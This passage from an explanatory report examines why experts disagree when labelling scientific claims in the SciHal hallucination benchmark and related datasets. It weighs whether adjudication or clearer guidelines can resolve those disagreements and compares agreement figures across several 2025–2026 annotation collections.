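### Whether adjudication and better guidelines solve the problem

One could argue that two people can disagree even when there is a right answer. People misread abstracts and overlook passages, and a third expert can correct these mistakes. Clearer guidelines can settle the remaining cases in advance. The SciHal table can help test this argument because it shows how the other expert judged each of the 861 claims that only one expert considered supported.

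| Label from the expert who did not consider the claim supported | Claims | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, related or not | 376 | How much inference or background knowledge to allow |
| Misinterpretation or missing information | 282 | How much a claim may broaden or omit |
| Entity error, numeric error or opposite meaning | 203 | One expert misread or overlooked something |

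The last column is an interpretation, since the labels don't record the experts' reasons. If one expert sees full support and the other sees a wrong number or a reversed result, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. Such disagreements account for about a quarter of the 861 claims, and adjudication should resolve most of them. In the other three quarters, the experts seem to have applied different standards. A third expert can give each of these claims a final label, but the labels will be consistent only if every adjudicator applies the same standard.

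Other studies also find that disagreements reflect both mistakes and real ambiguity. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares how human judges and GPT-4o rated whether a passage supports an answer. The two disagreed mostly about partial support. Another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge, who had sometimes not read the passage carefully.

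When Seo and colleagues cleaned up their collection of 14 test sets, two people reviewed 344 items on which a model had disagreed with the published label. At first they agreed on 52.4% of the items, close to the SciHal figure for claims selected in a similar way. After a second round of review, 46% of the items remained ambiguous.

SciHal's experts already had written definitions, a decision tree and a trial round, so guidelines are not enough to make experts agree. The definitions were part of the problem. Cao and colleagues could not distinguish "missing information" from "related but unverifiable", and they got no answer when they asked the organisers to clarify. One of their prompts led the model to choose "missing information" far too often, and merging the two labels raised that prompt's accuracy on undisputed claims from 59% to 77%.

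Cao and colleagues also dispute the official label of a claim that compares ResUNet, a neural network that outlines structures in medical images, with older level-set methods. The two abstracts describe level-set methods for breast ultrasound but don't mention ResUNet. The official label is "related but unverifiable", but the three experts they consulted all chose "unrelated and unverifiable". The official label seems to fit the written definition better, since the claim and the abstracts share a broad topic. If it does, the experts' unanimous disagreement shows that the definition needs work.

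Better guidelines can instead give difficult cases their own labels. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* for 2,044 sentences from summaries of news and other general texts. One label covers sentences that are supported only with outside knowledge. In one example, a summary says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times, while the article mentions only his green jackets, which are the winner's prize. Another label covers sentences with several possible readings.

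On average, about 9% of the models' sentences needed outside knowledge, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. Whether a test counts the 9% as errors can therefore affect the results more than the errors that everyone would recognise. Labelling sentences that need outside knowledge separately lets readers see the results both ways, though it doesn't settle whether those sentences are errors.

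### Expert-labelled sets from 2026

SciHal does not appear to have had a second edition. Another task from the same 2025 workshop, on checking climate claims, returned in 2026, according to NFDI4DS's *Shared Task on Scientific Fact-Checking and Disinformation Narrative Classification of Climate-related Claims*. Agreement was much higher in two other collections from 2026 than in SciHal, though under easier conditions.

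Liu and colleagues built a collection of 1,453 citations, some accurate and some misreporting the cited paper. They report a kappa of 0.76 for agreement between two annotators, but they measured it on only 15 citations, so the true value is very uncertain. A machine-learning expert later checked citations on which the two annotators had agreed, and confirmed 83% of those labels in one part of the collection and all of them in the other.

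*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, reports a kappa of 0.92 between experts and reviewers on whether an answer contained an error. Kappa fell to 0.80 when they had to choose the specific type of error. The experts had verified reference answers to compare against, which makes the task simpler than checking a claim against up to 20 abstracts. The figures also cover all the answers, including those that were easier to label.

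Some scientific claims are easier to label. Experts reached an alpha of 0.76 on the biomedical part of LongSciVerify, where they checked one sentence against two short passages. Seo and colleagues found only one ambiguous item among 90 from SciFact. Agreement seems to depend on how much the checker has to read and how finely the labels divide the errors, as well as on the subject.

The SciHal organisers could make their test more informative without collecting new labels by publishing both experts' labels for each disputed claim. Researchers could then score a detector separately on the claims where the experts agreed, and report which expert's labels it matched more often on the rest.
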